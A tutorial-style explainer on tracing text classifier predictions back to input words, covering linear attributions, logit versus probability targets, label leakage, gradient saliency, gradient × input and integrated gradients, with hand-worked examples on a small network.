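# Tracing a text classifier's predictions back to the input words

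## What does it mean to trace a prediction back to words?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail, favourable or unfavourable film reviews, or twenty discussion topics. It learns from documents that people have labelled. The usual choice today is a fine-tuned encoder, a neural network trained first on large amounts of general text and then on the labelled documents. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that these encoders match or beat large language models in accuracy on every benchmark it covers, at a tenth to a hundredth of the running cost.

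A text classifier outputs a class and a probability without giving reasons. Attribution methods work backward from that output to give each word in the text a number for its influence. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this feature attribution and list debugging among its uses. For example, if a classifier files a post under medicine, its developer would like to know whether the word "symptoms" was responsible, or the name of someone who often posts there.

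### The linear case

For the simplest classifiers, these numbers take almost no extra work to compute. A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and represents a document by one value per vocabulary word. The value is zero if the word is absent, and otherwise its count or a count adjusted upward for words that occur in few documents. If the classifier is also linear, it has a weight for each word and class, plus one constant per class, called the bias. To score a class, it multiplies each word's value by its weight for that class, then adds up the products and the bias. The result is the class's logit, or score, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

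Since the logit is already a sum over words, dividing it among them takes no theory. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, write the share of word i in a class's logit as

R_i = w_i · x_i + b / D

where w_i is the word's weight for that class, x_i its value, b the class's bias and D the number of different words in the document. Take a document with "shuttle" twice, "nurse" once and "of" three times, and let their weights for the class space be 2, −1 and 0.1, with a bias of 0.3. The products are 4, −1 and 0.3. Each word also gets a third of the bias, so the final numbers are 4.1, −0.9 and 0.4. They add up to 3.6, which is exactly the logit.

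Each word's share of the bias is only a convention, since no word is responsible for the bias. Splitting it equally doesn't change the ranking of the words, though it can flip the sign of a word whose own product is close to zero. The rest of the score can be divided in only one way, at least once absence counts as zero. Linear classifiers can also be nearly as accurate as neural networks. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of discussion posts on twenty topics, the linear model that Arras and colleagues trained got 80.10% of the test posts right, and the best of their three neural networks got 80.19%.

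Numbers like 4.1 and −0.9 are word scores. Each belongs to a target class, the class whose logit the calculation divides among the words. The target class need not be the one the classifier predicted. For example, we can ask which words raised the logit for medicine in a post classified as space, and the list will differ from the one for space. A positive score means that the word raised the target class's logit in this document, a negative score means that it lowered the logit, and a score near zero means that it made little difference.

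A score means only that, even when the arithmetic is exact, though readers can easily infer more. Suppose that some posts end with a footer advertising "the space newsletter", that the footer is equally common on every topic, and that the word "newsletter" occurs nowhere else. In a post with the footer, "newsletter" is counted once and "space" is counted one more time than it is used in the rest of the post. Subtracting the count of "newsletter" from the count of "space" therefore leaves only the uses outside the footer, so a good linear classifier may well give "space" a weight of 1 and "newsletter" a weight of −1. "Newsletter" then has a negative score for the class space, although it is just as common in space posts as in any others.

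The algebra comes from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025), which uses x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where s is the signal and d is the nuisance. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor. It carries no information about the class, but it helps remove the nuisance from a feature that does. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that suppressors undermine much of what people want from attribution. Most popular methods give suppressors non-zero scores, so a high score cannot establish that a word has any statistical link with the class. The objection to that inference is sound, but the score still correctly describes the classifier, since deleting "newsletter" from a post and leaving everything else in place does raise the logit for space by 1.

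### From word vectors to probabilities

A bag-of-words model cannot represent that "doctor" and "physician" are related, because each word has its own slot. Neural classifiers replace the slot with a word vector, or embedding, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts so that words with similar uses can end up with similar lists. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (Goldberg, 2015) gives the usual length as 50 to a few hundred numbers. The network looks up the vector of every word in the document and combines the vectors by laying them end to end or adding them.

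The combined numbers then pass through one or more hidden layers. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a non-linear function to the result. A common one is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. As Goldberg points out, a stack of purely linear layers is still a linear function of its input, so without something like ReLU the extra layers could do nothing that a single layer could not.

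A final linear layer turns the last hidden layer into one logit per class. A logit can be any real number. Softmax converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Every probability therefore depends on every logit, which is one reason attribution methods usually start from the target class's logit rather than its probability.

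The following example network has all of these parts and is small enough to compute by hand. It has three classes (space, medicine and law) and word vectors of length two. The document is "orbit doctor the", and the vectors are (2, 0) for "orbit", (0, 1) for "doctor" and (0.5, 0.5) for "the".

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the word vectors, s | (2, 0) + (0, 1) + (0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 1.5) |
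| Hidden unit h1 | ReLU(s1 − s2) = ReLU(2.5 − 1.5) | 1 |
| Hidden unit h2 | ReLU(s2) = ReLU(1.5) | 1.5 |
| Logit for space | 3 · h1 | 3 |
| Logit for medicine | h2 | 1.5 |
| Logit for law | constant | 0 |
| Probability of space | e^3 / (e^3 + e^1.5 + e^0) = 20.09 / 25.57 | 0.79 |
| Probability of medicine | 4.48 / 25.57 | 0.18 |
| Probability of law | 1 / 25.57 | 0.04 |

The classifier predicts space. The probabilities add up to one before rounding. The first number in each vector roughly measures astronomy, and the second roughly measures medicine. Hidden unit h1 is active only when the document has more of the first than of the second. Neither hidden unit feeds into the logit for law, so that logit stays at 0 whatever the document contains.

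Real networks differ mainly in size and wiring. The most accurate one that Arras and colleagues trained takes up to 400 words, each represented by 300 numbers. It slides 800 filters across every pair of neighbouring words, keeps each filter's highest value in the document, and computes twenty logits from those 800 values. Tracing a logit back through the network gives 300 numbers for every word. One way to combine them into a single score for the word is to add them up.

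### Why hidden layers leave a choice

Many attribution methods build on the gradient. If one number in a word vector changes by a tiny amount, the resulting change in the target logit divided by the change in the number is the slope for that number. The gradient is the list of slopes for all the input numbers. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the whole list in one backward pass. In a linear bag-of-words model, the slope for a word is its weight, which is the same in every document. In a network with hidden layers, the slopes can differ between documents, and they describe only the effect of small changes to the given document's word vectors.

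A slope also differs from a contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with money. Two investments, x1 and x2, grow over ten years to a total of 1.05 · x1 + 10 · x2. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the slopes, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would have contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. Similarly, "which words mattered?" could be a question about slopes or about contributions, and the correct answer depends on which is meant.

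In a linear model, multiplying an input's slope by its value gives its contribution. This can fail when the network contains a ReLU. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the example of a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x increases from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so slope times value is also zero, even though only x could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

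Instead of using slopes, one can run the network on shorter documents. In the small network above, an empty document has a space logit of 0. "Orbit" alone gives s = (2, 0), so h1 = 2 and the logit is 6. "Doctor" alone gives s = (0, 1), so h1 = ReLU(−1) = 0 and the logit is 0. Together they give s = (2, 1), h1 = 1 and a logit of 3. How much of that 3 is due to "doctor" depends on the order in which the words are added. If "orbit" comes first, adding "doctor" lowers the logit from 6 to 3, so "orbit" scores 6 and "doctor" scores −3. If "doctor" comes first, the logit stays at 0 until "orbit" raises it to 3, so "orbit" scores 3 and "doctor" scores 0. Both pairs of scores add up to the logit, but "doctor" is strong evidence against space in the first and irrelevant in the second. Nothing in the network makes either order more correct.

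Averaging over the two orders is a reasonable compromise, but not the only one. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x1, x2) as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), which raises the output from 0 to 1. Averaging over orders gives each input half the credit. Their own method, integrated gradients, moves both inputs along a straight line and adds up the slopes along the way. It gives x1 all the credit, because x1 is the smaller of the two on that line. They concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

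Word scores also depend on the baseline, the neutral input with which a method compares the document. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) apply integrated gradients to the product x1 · x2 at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets a score of 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who publishes word scores should publish those assumptions with them.

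Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of the problem. They required the scores of any group of features to add up to the change in the output when the whole group is removed. If the model behaves linearly, all five methods they studied meet this requirement and return the same scores. Otherwise, none of them can meet it for groups of every size, because one number per word can't fully record what words do in combination. The problem is less severe when words interact less. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews by sentiment, the five methods agreed because the network treated each word almost independently of its context.

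Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, bound the disagreement between attribution methods. They considered methods that meet three common requirements. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline, a feature that never affects the output must score zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models must be the same weighted sum of their scores. For a smooth model, every such method returns the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model cause only small changes in the scores, the remainder can grow no faster than the model's curvature. For a linear model the remainder is zero, so with a baseline of zero each feature's score is its weight times its value. The greater a network's curvature, the more two methods that meet these requirements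 can differ in how they rank the same words.

### Input words and training documents

Asking why a classifier chose space can also mean asking which training documents made it do so. Zhang and colleagues call this data attribution. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a tiny regression model to show how this differs from feature attribution. The true rule is y = x1 + x2, but x2 is zero in every training example except one. If the trained model then receives a new input in which only x2 is non-zero, feature attribution identifies x2, while data attribution identifies the one training example from which the model could have learned anything about x2.

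Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, studied both questions in classifiers built on BERT, a widely used encoder. To find the influential training examples, they estimated how a prediction would shift if a given example counted for slightly more in training. Retraining the sentiment classifier supported these estimates reasonably well. Its confidence in a prediction fell by 6.0% on average when they removed the 10% of examples that most supported that prediction, against 1.7% when they removed 10% at random. They then compared the influential examples with the words that had the highest gradient-based scores. For sentiment, training sentences containing the top-scoring word tended to be influential. For natural language inference, where the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another,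 the relation was reversed.

Gradient-based and relevance-based word scores measure only how the input words affect a prediction. If "nurse" has a score of −0.9 for the "space" class, that is its effect on one logit in one document. The score would be the same whether the classifier learned the pattern from a thousand training posts or from two.

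## Should the tracing start from the class score or from the probability?

An attribution method can trace either the target class's logit or its probability back to the words, and the choice can change the size, rank and even the sign of a word's attribution.

The small network from earlier gave "orbit doctor the" a 0.79 probability of space, ahead of medicine and law. The scores below come from gradient × input, which multiplies each number in a word's vector by the slope for that number and adds up the products. For the space logit, the slopes are 3 and −3, so "orbit", with the vector (2, 0), gets 3 · 2 − 3 · 0 = 6.

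| Starting point | orbit | doctor | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for space | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| Probability of space | 1.01 | −0.64 | −0.07 |
| Logit for space minus logit for medicine | 6 | −4 | −0.5 |

"The" has the vector (0.5, 0.5). Its two components cancel out in the first hidden unit, so it has no effect on the logit for space. But it raises the logit for medicine by 0.5 through the second hidden unit. Because the probabilities have to add up to one, this lowers the probability of space. Deleting "the" leaves the logit for space at 3 and raises the probability of space from 0.79 to 0.84.

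### The gradient of a probability

Let z_k be the logit of class k and p_k its probability, and let c be the target class. Softmax sets p_c = e^(z_c) / S, where S is the sum of e^(z_k) over all classes. Taking logarithms gives log p_c = z_c − log S. The next step is to take the gradient, written ∇, of both sides. On the left it is ∇p_c / p_c. On the right, the gradient of log S is the sum of e^(z_k) / S · ∇z_k, and e^(z_k) / S is just p_k. Multiplying through by p_c gives

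∇p_c = p_c · (∇z_c − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k)

The sum is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by probability. A small change to a word vector therefore raises the target's probability only if it raises the target's logit by more than it raises the logits on average. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, writes the same result as a series of comparisons with the other classes:

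∇p_c = p_c · Σ_(k≠c) p_k (∇z_c − ∇z_k)

"Doctor" scores −3 for the space logit, 1 for medicine and 0 for law, so its space score is 4 below its medicine score and 3 below its law score. Its score from the probability is 0.786 · (0.175 · (−4) + 0.039 · (−3)), or −0.64. A word's support for a rival class lowers its score from the probability, and lowers it more if the rival is more probable.

### What happens when the classifier is nearly certain

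Suppose the document contains "orbit" twice. The logit for space rises from 3 to 9, and the probability rises to 0.9993. Each "orbit" still scores 6 when traced from the logit, but its score falls from 1.01 to 0.004 when traced from the probability. It falls because the formula multiplies each comparison with a rival class by that rival's probability, and those probabilities are now tiny.

Rewriting the formula separates this shrinkage from the rest. Let α_k be rival k's share of the probability that the target leaves over, so that α_k = p_k / (1 − p_c). Then

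∇p_c = p_c (1 − p_c) · (∇z_c − Σ_(k≠c) α_k ∇z_k)

The factor p_c (1 − p_c) is 0.25 when the target's probability is one half, and it approaches zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. It is the same for every word in a document, so it doesn't affect their ranking by gradient × input. It matters when someone adds up word scores over many documents, because the documents the classifier is surest about then add almost nothing to the total, and neither do documents in which the target class has a very low probability.

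When the probability is extremely close to 1, rounding can also spoil the ranking. Cai reports an image that a network classified as an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10^−15, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The heat map traced from the probability failed to highlight the animal, but the one traced from the logit highlighted it correctly. Cai fixes this by starting from the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability. As the probability approaches 1, the logarithm's contribution becomes negligible, leaving the heat map traced from the logit.

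Methods that do not rely on the slope at a single point can also lose signal to saturation. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) introduced DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's value with its value on a neutral input. In one example, two inputs add up to a logit, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability. With both inputs at zero, the probability is 0.5. If one input rises to 100, the probability rises to 1, and that input gets all the credit for the increase of 0.5. If both rise to 100, they share the same increase and get 0.25 each. Tracing from the logit gives an input of 100 a score of 100 in both cases.

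The same ceiling makes probabilities a poor way to rank whole texts. Vanni, Corneli and colleagues (2020), in *From text saliency to linguistic objects*, trained a network to recognise which president gave a speech and then looked for the passages most typical of each one. Softmax gave many passages a probability of almost 1, so they ranked the passages by logit instead. Logits distinguish these passages, but a passage can have a high logit for one president simply because its logits for all the presidents are high.

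### Adding the same amount to every logit

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding t to every logit multiplies each e^(z_k) and their sum S by e^t, so the probabilities stay the same. This holds for every possible document, even if t varies from one to another, but then the gradient of t is added to the gradient of every logit.

In the small network, the second hidden unit has output weights of 0 for space, 1 for medicine and 0 for law. Changing them to 5, 6 and 5 adds 7.5 to each logit for "orbit doctor the". The classifier still gives the same probabilities on any text. Traced from the space logit, however, "orbit" now scores 6, "doctor" 2 and "the" 2.5, so "doctor" now counts as evidence for space. The scores traced from the probability are still 1.01, −0.64 and −0.07, and those from the difference between space and medicine do not change either.

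In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) use this property of softmax to argue that a single logit and its gradient are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies the argument to an image network by making all the logits depend strongly on one corner of the network's final pooling layer. This change badly distorted the heat maps traced from the logits, but the probabilities and the heat maps traced from them stayed the same.

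These cases are constructed, and nothing in ordinary training pushes a model toward anything so extreme. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training puts no pressure on the shared shift, because softmax cancels it. The slopes of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, confirm this for the last layer. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive a slope of p_k − 1 for the correct class's logit and p_k for every other logit, and these slopes add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the changes to a hidden unit's output weights therefore also add up to zero, so the average of those weights across classes stays at its random starting value. If the starting weights are small, the shared part may well stay small too.

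Logit gradients could be arbitrary, yet they look sensible in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that this is because a logit also reflects how typical the input is of its class. In their experiments on images, gradients became more informative when training strengthened this link and less informative when training weakened it. If they are right, tracing from a logit can give a word a high score because it is typical of the class, even if it is just as typical of another.

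### Subtracting the other classes

DeepLIFT corrects for the shared shift by centring the output weights. For each hidden unit, it averages the unit's weights across all classes and subtracts that average from each weight. This doesn't change the probabilities, and a hidden unit that contributes equally to every class now has a weight of zero for each of them. In the small network, the first hidden unit's weights of 3, 0 and 0 become 2, −1 and −1. The second unit's weights become −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, whether they started as 0, 1 and 0 or as 5, 6 and 5. Tracing from the centred logit for space gives "orbit" a score of 4, "doctor" −2.33 and "the" −0.17. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents the later version of the method, which keeps both the centring and the preference for logits.

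*Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze, 2020) applies the correction directly to the word scores of text classifiers. The classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide filters over short runs of words. The method computes each run's contribution to every class, then subtracts its mean contribution to the other classes from its contribution to the target class. With k classes, this gives k / (k − 1) times the result of subtracting the mean over all classes, so the ranking is the same. In the small network, the factor is 3/2 and the scores are 6, −3.5 and −0.25.

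One of their classifiers sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. It correctly decided that "who was the star witness at the senate watergate hearings?" asks for a person. "Who" contributed 0.37 to that class and an average of −0.14 to the other five, so its score is the difference, 0.51. Subtraction can also change how words and phrases rank. In the review "great pocket pc phone combination", "great" contributed slightly more to the positive class than the phrase "great pocket pc" did, 0.082 against 0.079. But the phrase counted more heavily against the negative class, so it scored higher after subtraction, 0.192 against 0.179.

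When there are many classes, averaging over the others dilutes the one or two real competitors. Wang and Wang discuss two alternatives in *Why Not Other Classes?*. The first subtracts only the scores for the strongest competitor, as in the table's last row. The second subtracts a weighted average of the scores for all the other classes, using the weights α_k from above. For the small network, this weighted contrast gives "orbit" 6, "doctor" −3.82 and "the" −0.41. Multiplying these by p_c (1 − p_c), or 0.168, gives exactly the scores we get by starting from the probability. Wang and Wang prove that this equivalence holds for gradient methods in general.

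Starting from the log-odds, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), therefore also gives the weighted contrast. The log-odds have no upper limit, so the scores do not shrink as the classifier becomes certain, and a shift shared by all the logits cancels out. Cai's sum of logit and log-probability avoids the shrinkage, but a shared shift still affects it because its first term is a single logit.

Most experiments on these choices use images, where the effect is easy to see. In an early comparison, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) replaced small patches of a photograph with plausible alternatives and recorded how the network's output changed. For a photograph of an elephant, the three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three logits looked much alike, since the same features identify any elephant. The maps computed after softmax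 differed, and they showed that the network used the ears to tell the three classes apart. Logit maps could well look alike for text too, when classes share much of their vocabulary.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments and largely confirmed the results. Nudging pixels along the logit's gradient raised the logit most, while nudging them along the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. They also took bird photographs in which the runner-up species had a probability above 0.1, kept only the regions that favoured the runner-up, and blurred the rest. The runner-up's share of the top two species' combined probability was 0.29 at first. It rose to 0.46 with regions chosen by Grad-CAM, a common logit-based method, and to 0.76 with regions chosen by the same method applied to the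 probability. Subtracting the plain mean over the other species produced maps almost identical to the logit's. The average over the other classes was therefore small in that network, which suggests that the similarity between species was a much bigger problem there than the shared shift.

### Matching the starting point to the question

The log-odds of space are a good starting point for explaining why a post was classified as space rather than anything else. With gradient × input, starting from the probability ranks the words within a document in the same order, and the scores approximate changes in the probability itself, which is useful when a decision depends on a threshold. The difference between the space and medicine logits is a more direct starting point for explaining why the post was classified as space rather than medicine. This kind of difference suits misclassified documents,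 where it can compare the predicted class with the correct one. With only two classes, the difference between the logits completely determines the probability.

A single logit is the right choice when each class has its own yes-or-no output, as in classifiers that can assign several topics to one document. Without a softmax, one class's score doesn't affect another's probability, so Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze subtract nothing in that case. With softmax, the logit shows only what the network adds to one class's score, and centring is a sensible precaution.

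Contrasts have their own pitfall, as the class law shows. Its logit is always 0 in the original network, so every word scores 0 when the tracing starts from that logit. When it starts from the probability of law, "orbit" scores −0.18 and "doctor" scores 0.09. The network has learned nothing about law, and "doctor" gets a positive score only because it weakens space. Deleting "doctor" would indeed cut the probability of law from 0.039 to 0.002, but a reader who saw the word at the top of the list for law could easily conclude that the network associates doctors with legal topics. Computing the scores for the centred logits of all three classes helps expose such cases, because "doctor" then has a much larger effect on space than on law.

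Lerma and Lucas generally recommend starting from the probability, except for methods that saturation affects badly. Saturation affects integrated gradients less, because the probability still changes along part of the method's path from the baseline. In practice, the choice often depends on the software. Wang and Wang note that classifiers built in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, usually output logits rather than probabilities. Popular attribution tools therefore often apply integrated gradients to logits, although its inventors designed it for probabilities. As a result, two people who report "integrated gradients for the class space" may have traced different quantities, one the logit and the other the probability.

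### Label leakage

Whether the tracing starts from the class score or the probability, the user has to choose a target class, and that choice can bias the reader's conclusion. In the small network, only "orbit" has a positive score for the space logit. A document containing only "orbit" has a 0.995 probability of space, compared with 0.79 for the full text. For the medicine logit, only "doctor" and "the" have positive scores. A document containing just those two words has a 0.69 probability of medicine, compared with 0.18 for the full text. Someone who reads only the words with positive scores will find whichever class the user chose convincing.

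Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage when the target is the document's true class. The top-ranked words can then predict that class better than the entire document does, because the ranking puts evidence for other classes at the bottom. Their example is a hospital note that contains "pt denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. Without "denies", which counts against readmission, the chance might appear to be 80%.

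Jethani and colleagues prove that using the predicted class instead of the true one prevents leakage on average, since the ranking then contains only information that was already in the text. They also prove that the selected words can still make the predicted class look too likely in individual documents.

They tested seven class-specific attribution methods on heart recordings, eye photographs and hospital discharge summaries. A separate model, trained on inputs with random parts hidden, predicted the label from the top-ranked features alone. When the rankings used the true label, many of the methods picked features that gave better predictions than the full input on all three datasets. Errors in the separate model could explain some of this advantage. But two alternative methods, which cannot leak the label on average, had a much smaller advantage, so leakage probably explains most of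 it.

Those alternatives give a feature a high score if it helps to reproduce the probabilities of all the classes, whichever class it favours. On the discharge summaries, they offered no advantage over the class-specific methods once those methods used the predicted class. The best class-specific methods had an average log-likelihood of −0.614 and the better alternative had −0.618 (higher is better), with overlapping confidence intervals.

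Class-specific scores remain appropriate when the user wants to know which words push documents toward or away from one class, such as medicine, across the whole collection. For a single document, Jethani and colleagues advise looking at the scores for every class, which means reading twenty lists if there are twenty topics. They concede that this may be too much to ask of a reader.

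## How do gradients become word scores?

Backpropagation starts from one logit and works back to the word vectors, multiplying slopes along the way. In the small network, the logit for space is 3 · h1, so it rises by 3 when h1 rises by 1. On "orbit doctor the", the unit h1 = ReLU(s1 − s2) is active, so its slope is 1 for s1 and −1 for s2. The logit's slopes are then 3 · 1 = 3 for s1 and 3 · (−1) = −3 for s2. If h1 were inactive, both would be zero, because an inactive ReLU has a slope of zero.

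The vector s is the sum of the word vectors, so adding 0.1 to the first number of any word's vector adds 0.1 to s1. The gradient is therefore the same, (3, −3), at "orbit", "doctor" and "the".

Each word has one slope per dimension of its vector, which can mean hundreds of slopes in a real network. To rank the words, a method has to combine each word's slopes into one number.

### Gradient saliency

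Gradient saliency scores a word by the size of the gradient at its vector. The usual measure of size is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. For the gradient (3, −3), this is √18, or about 4.24. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) uses the squared norm, which is 18. Early work on images used the largest absolute slope, which here is 3.

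Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Jacobian Scopes* that the norm is the largest change in the output that a tiny nudge to the word's vector can cause, divided by the length of the nudge. Moving the vector of "orbit" by a distance of 0.1 can raise the logit for space by at most 0.42, and the rise is largest when the vector's first number goes up and its second goes down by the same amount.

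The same is true of "doctor" and "the", so gradient saliency gives all three words a score of 18 and cannot rank them. The small network is an extreme case because it uses only the sum of the word vectors. In most networks, the gradient differs from word to word. For example, if a convolutional network keeps only the highest value of each filter, the gradient is zero at every word that didn't contribute to one of those values. But the score still measures local sensitivity, which is how much the logit would change if the word's vector changed slightly. A word can therefore score low despite adding a lot to the logit, if the logit no longer responds to small changes in its vector, and a word that adds nothing can score high.

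Gradient saliency scores also have no sign. Arras and colleagues show a post about space that contains the word "ride". When they traced classes other than motorcycles, relevance propagation gave "ride" a strongly negative score, but gradient saliency highlighted it mildly, in the same colour as words that support the class.

The choice between the norm and its square doesn't affect the ranking of words within a document, but it matters when the scores serve as weights. Arras and colleagues weighted each word vector in a post by its score, combined the weighted vectors into one document vector, and plotted the results. Squared norms separated the topics about as well as relevance propagation did. With plain norms the clusters partly overlapped, presumably because squaring gives the few words with large gradients much more weight.

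In an early application of saliency to text, *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) trained three recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They displayed each word as a row of 60 coloured cells, one for the absolute slope of the network's output along each dimension of the word's vector, and didn't combine the slopes into a single score per word. On "I hate the movie", all three networks had their largest slopes at "hate".

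The simplest network had large slopes only in the second clause of "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Yet it classified the sentence as very negative, and when Li and colleagues gave it the second clause alone, it confidently predicted a positive review. The first clause must therefore have decided the prediction, despite its small slopes. Li and colleagues suggest that first derivatives approximate highly non-linear networks too roughly. Saturation is a likely reason. This network's units use the tanh function, which flattens at both ends, so a word that has pushed a unit close to its limit can have a small slope.

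The norm is still used. Liu and colleagues applied it to large language models, tracing either the whole distribution over possible next words or its sharpness, rather than a single logit. These two versions beat established gradient-based methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

### Gradient × input

Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the word's vector and adds up the products, so the score also depends on the vector itself. For the space logit, it gives "orbit" a score of 6, "doctor" −3 and "the" 0. These scores rank the words, and their signs separate evidence for space from evidence against it.

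The gradient × input scores also add up to the logit, 3. This happens because the network has no biases, so doubling every word vector doubles the logit. Any network made only of weighted sums, ReLUs and maximums has this property, and its gradient × input scores always sum to the logit. Each score can therefore be read as a contribution, or share of the logit, whereas an 18 from gradient saliency can't. Arras and colleagues point out that squared norms add up to the squared size of the whole gradient, which isn't directly related to the amount of evidence for the class.

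The products need to keep their signs until after the addition. For "the", the products are 1.5 and −1.5, which sum to 0. Adding their absolute values instead would give "the" a score of 3, the same as "doctor", even though "the" has no effect on the logit.

This method was applied to text before the saliency maps of Li and colleagues. *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014) proposed scoring words by backpropagation, and Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) spelled out the calculation in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. They describe their scores as gradient magnitudes, but they take the gradient with respect to a set of switches rather than the word vector. Each position in the text has one switch for every word in the vocabulary, and only the actual word's switch is set to 1. The gradient for that switch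 is the gradient at the word vector multiplied by the vector and summed over its dimensions, so their score is gradient × input with the sign removed.

Denil and colleagues swapped the predicted label for the opposite one, then traced the training loss instead of a logit. With two classes, this ranks the words in the same order as the difference between the two logits would. They scored whole sentences the same way and used the scores to shorten film reviews. A separate, simple classifier got 83.04% of the full reviews right, compared with 82.84% when they kept only the highest-scoring fifth of the sentences and 73.20% when they kept a random fifth.

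### Integrated gradients

Most real networks have biases, which stop the gradient × input scores from adding up to the logit. For example, adding a bias of −0.5, so that h1 = ReLU(s1 − s2 − 0.5), lowers h1 from 1 to 0.5 on "orbit doctor the" and the logit for space from 3 to 1.5. The unit is still active, so the gradient remains (3, −3) and the scores remain 6, −3 and 0. They add up to 3, twice the new logit.

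Integrated gradients restores the balance by comparing the document with a baseline. Let x be the list of all the numbers in the document's word vectors, x' the corresponding list for the baseline, and F the output to explain. The score for the number x_i is

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the document. The integral is the average gradient with respect to x_i along that line, and multiplying it by the change in x_i gives the score for x_i. A word's score is the sum of these scores over the dimensions of its vector.

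The scores always satisfy

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x')

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of every input's slope times the full distance that input travels. Adding up these changes along the line gives the total change in the output, and the formula groups these changes by input.

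With a baseline in which every word vector is zero, s at position α is α · (2.5, 1.5), so h1 = ReLU(α − 0.5). The unit is inactive on the first half of the line and active on the second, which makes the average gradient (1.5, −1.5). "Orbit" gets 2 · 1.5 = 3, "doctor" gets −1.5 and "the" gets 0. These scores add up to 1.5, the difference between the document's logit and the baseline's logit of 0. In the original network without the bias, h1 is active along the whole line, so integrated gradients and gradient × input agree.

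| Network with the bias | orbit | doctor | the | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency (squared norm) | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Logit with the word minus logit without it | 1.5 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |

Completeness constrains only the total of the scores, so a word's score can differ from the effect of deleting that word, as the last row shows. Deleting "doctor" raises the logit by 3, which gradient × input gets right and integrated gradients underestimates. Deleting "orbit" lowers the logit by only 1.5, because the logit can't fall below zero, and both methods overestimate this drop.

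Software can't evaluate the slope at every point on the line, so it uses a sum:

1. Choose a baseline and a number of steps, m.
2. For each k from 1 to m, build the input that lies k/m of the way from the baseline to the document, and compute the gradient of the target output there.
3. Average the m gradients.
4. Multiply the average by the difference between the document and the baseline, number by number.
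5. Add up the products for each word.
6. Compare the total with F(x) − F(x'), and increase m if they are too far apart.

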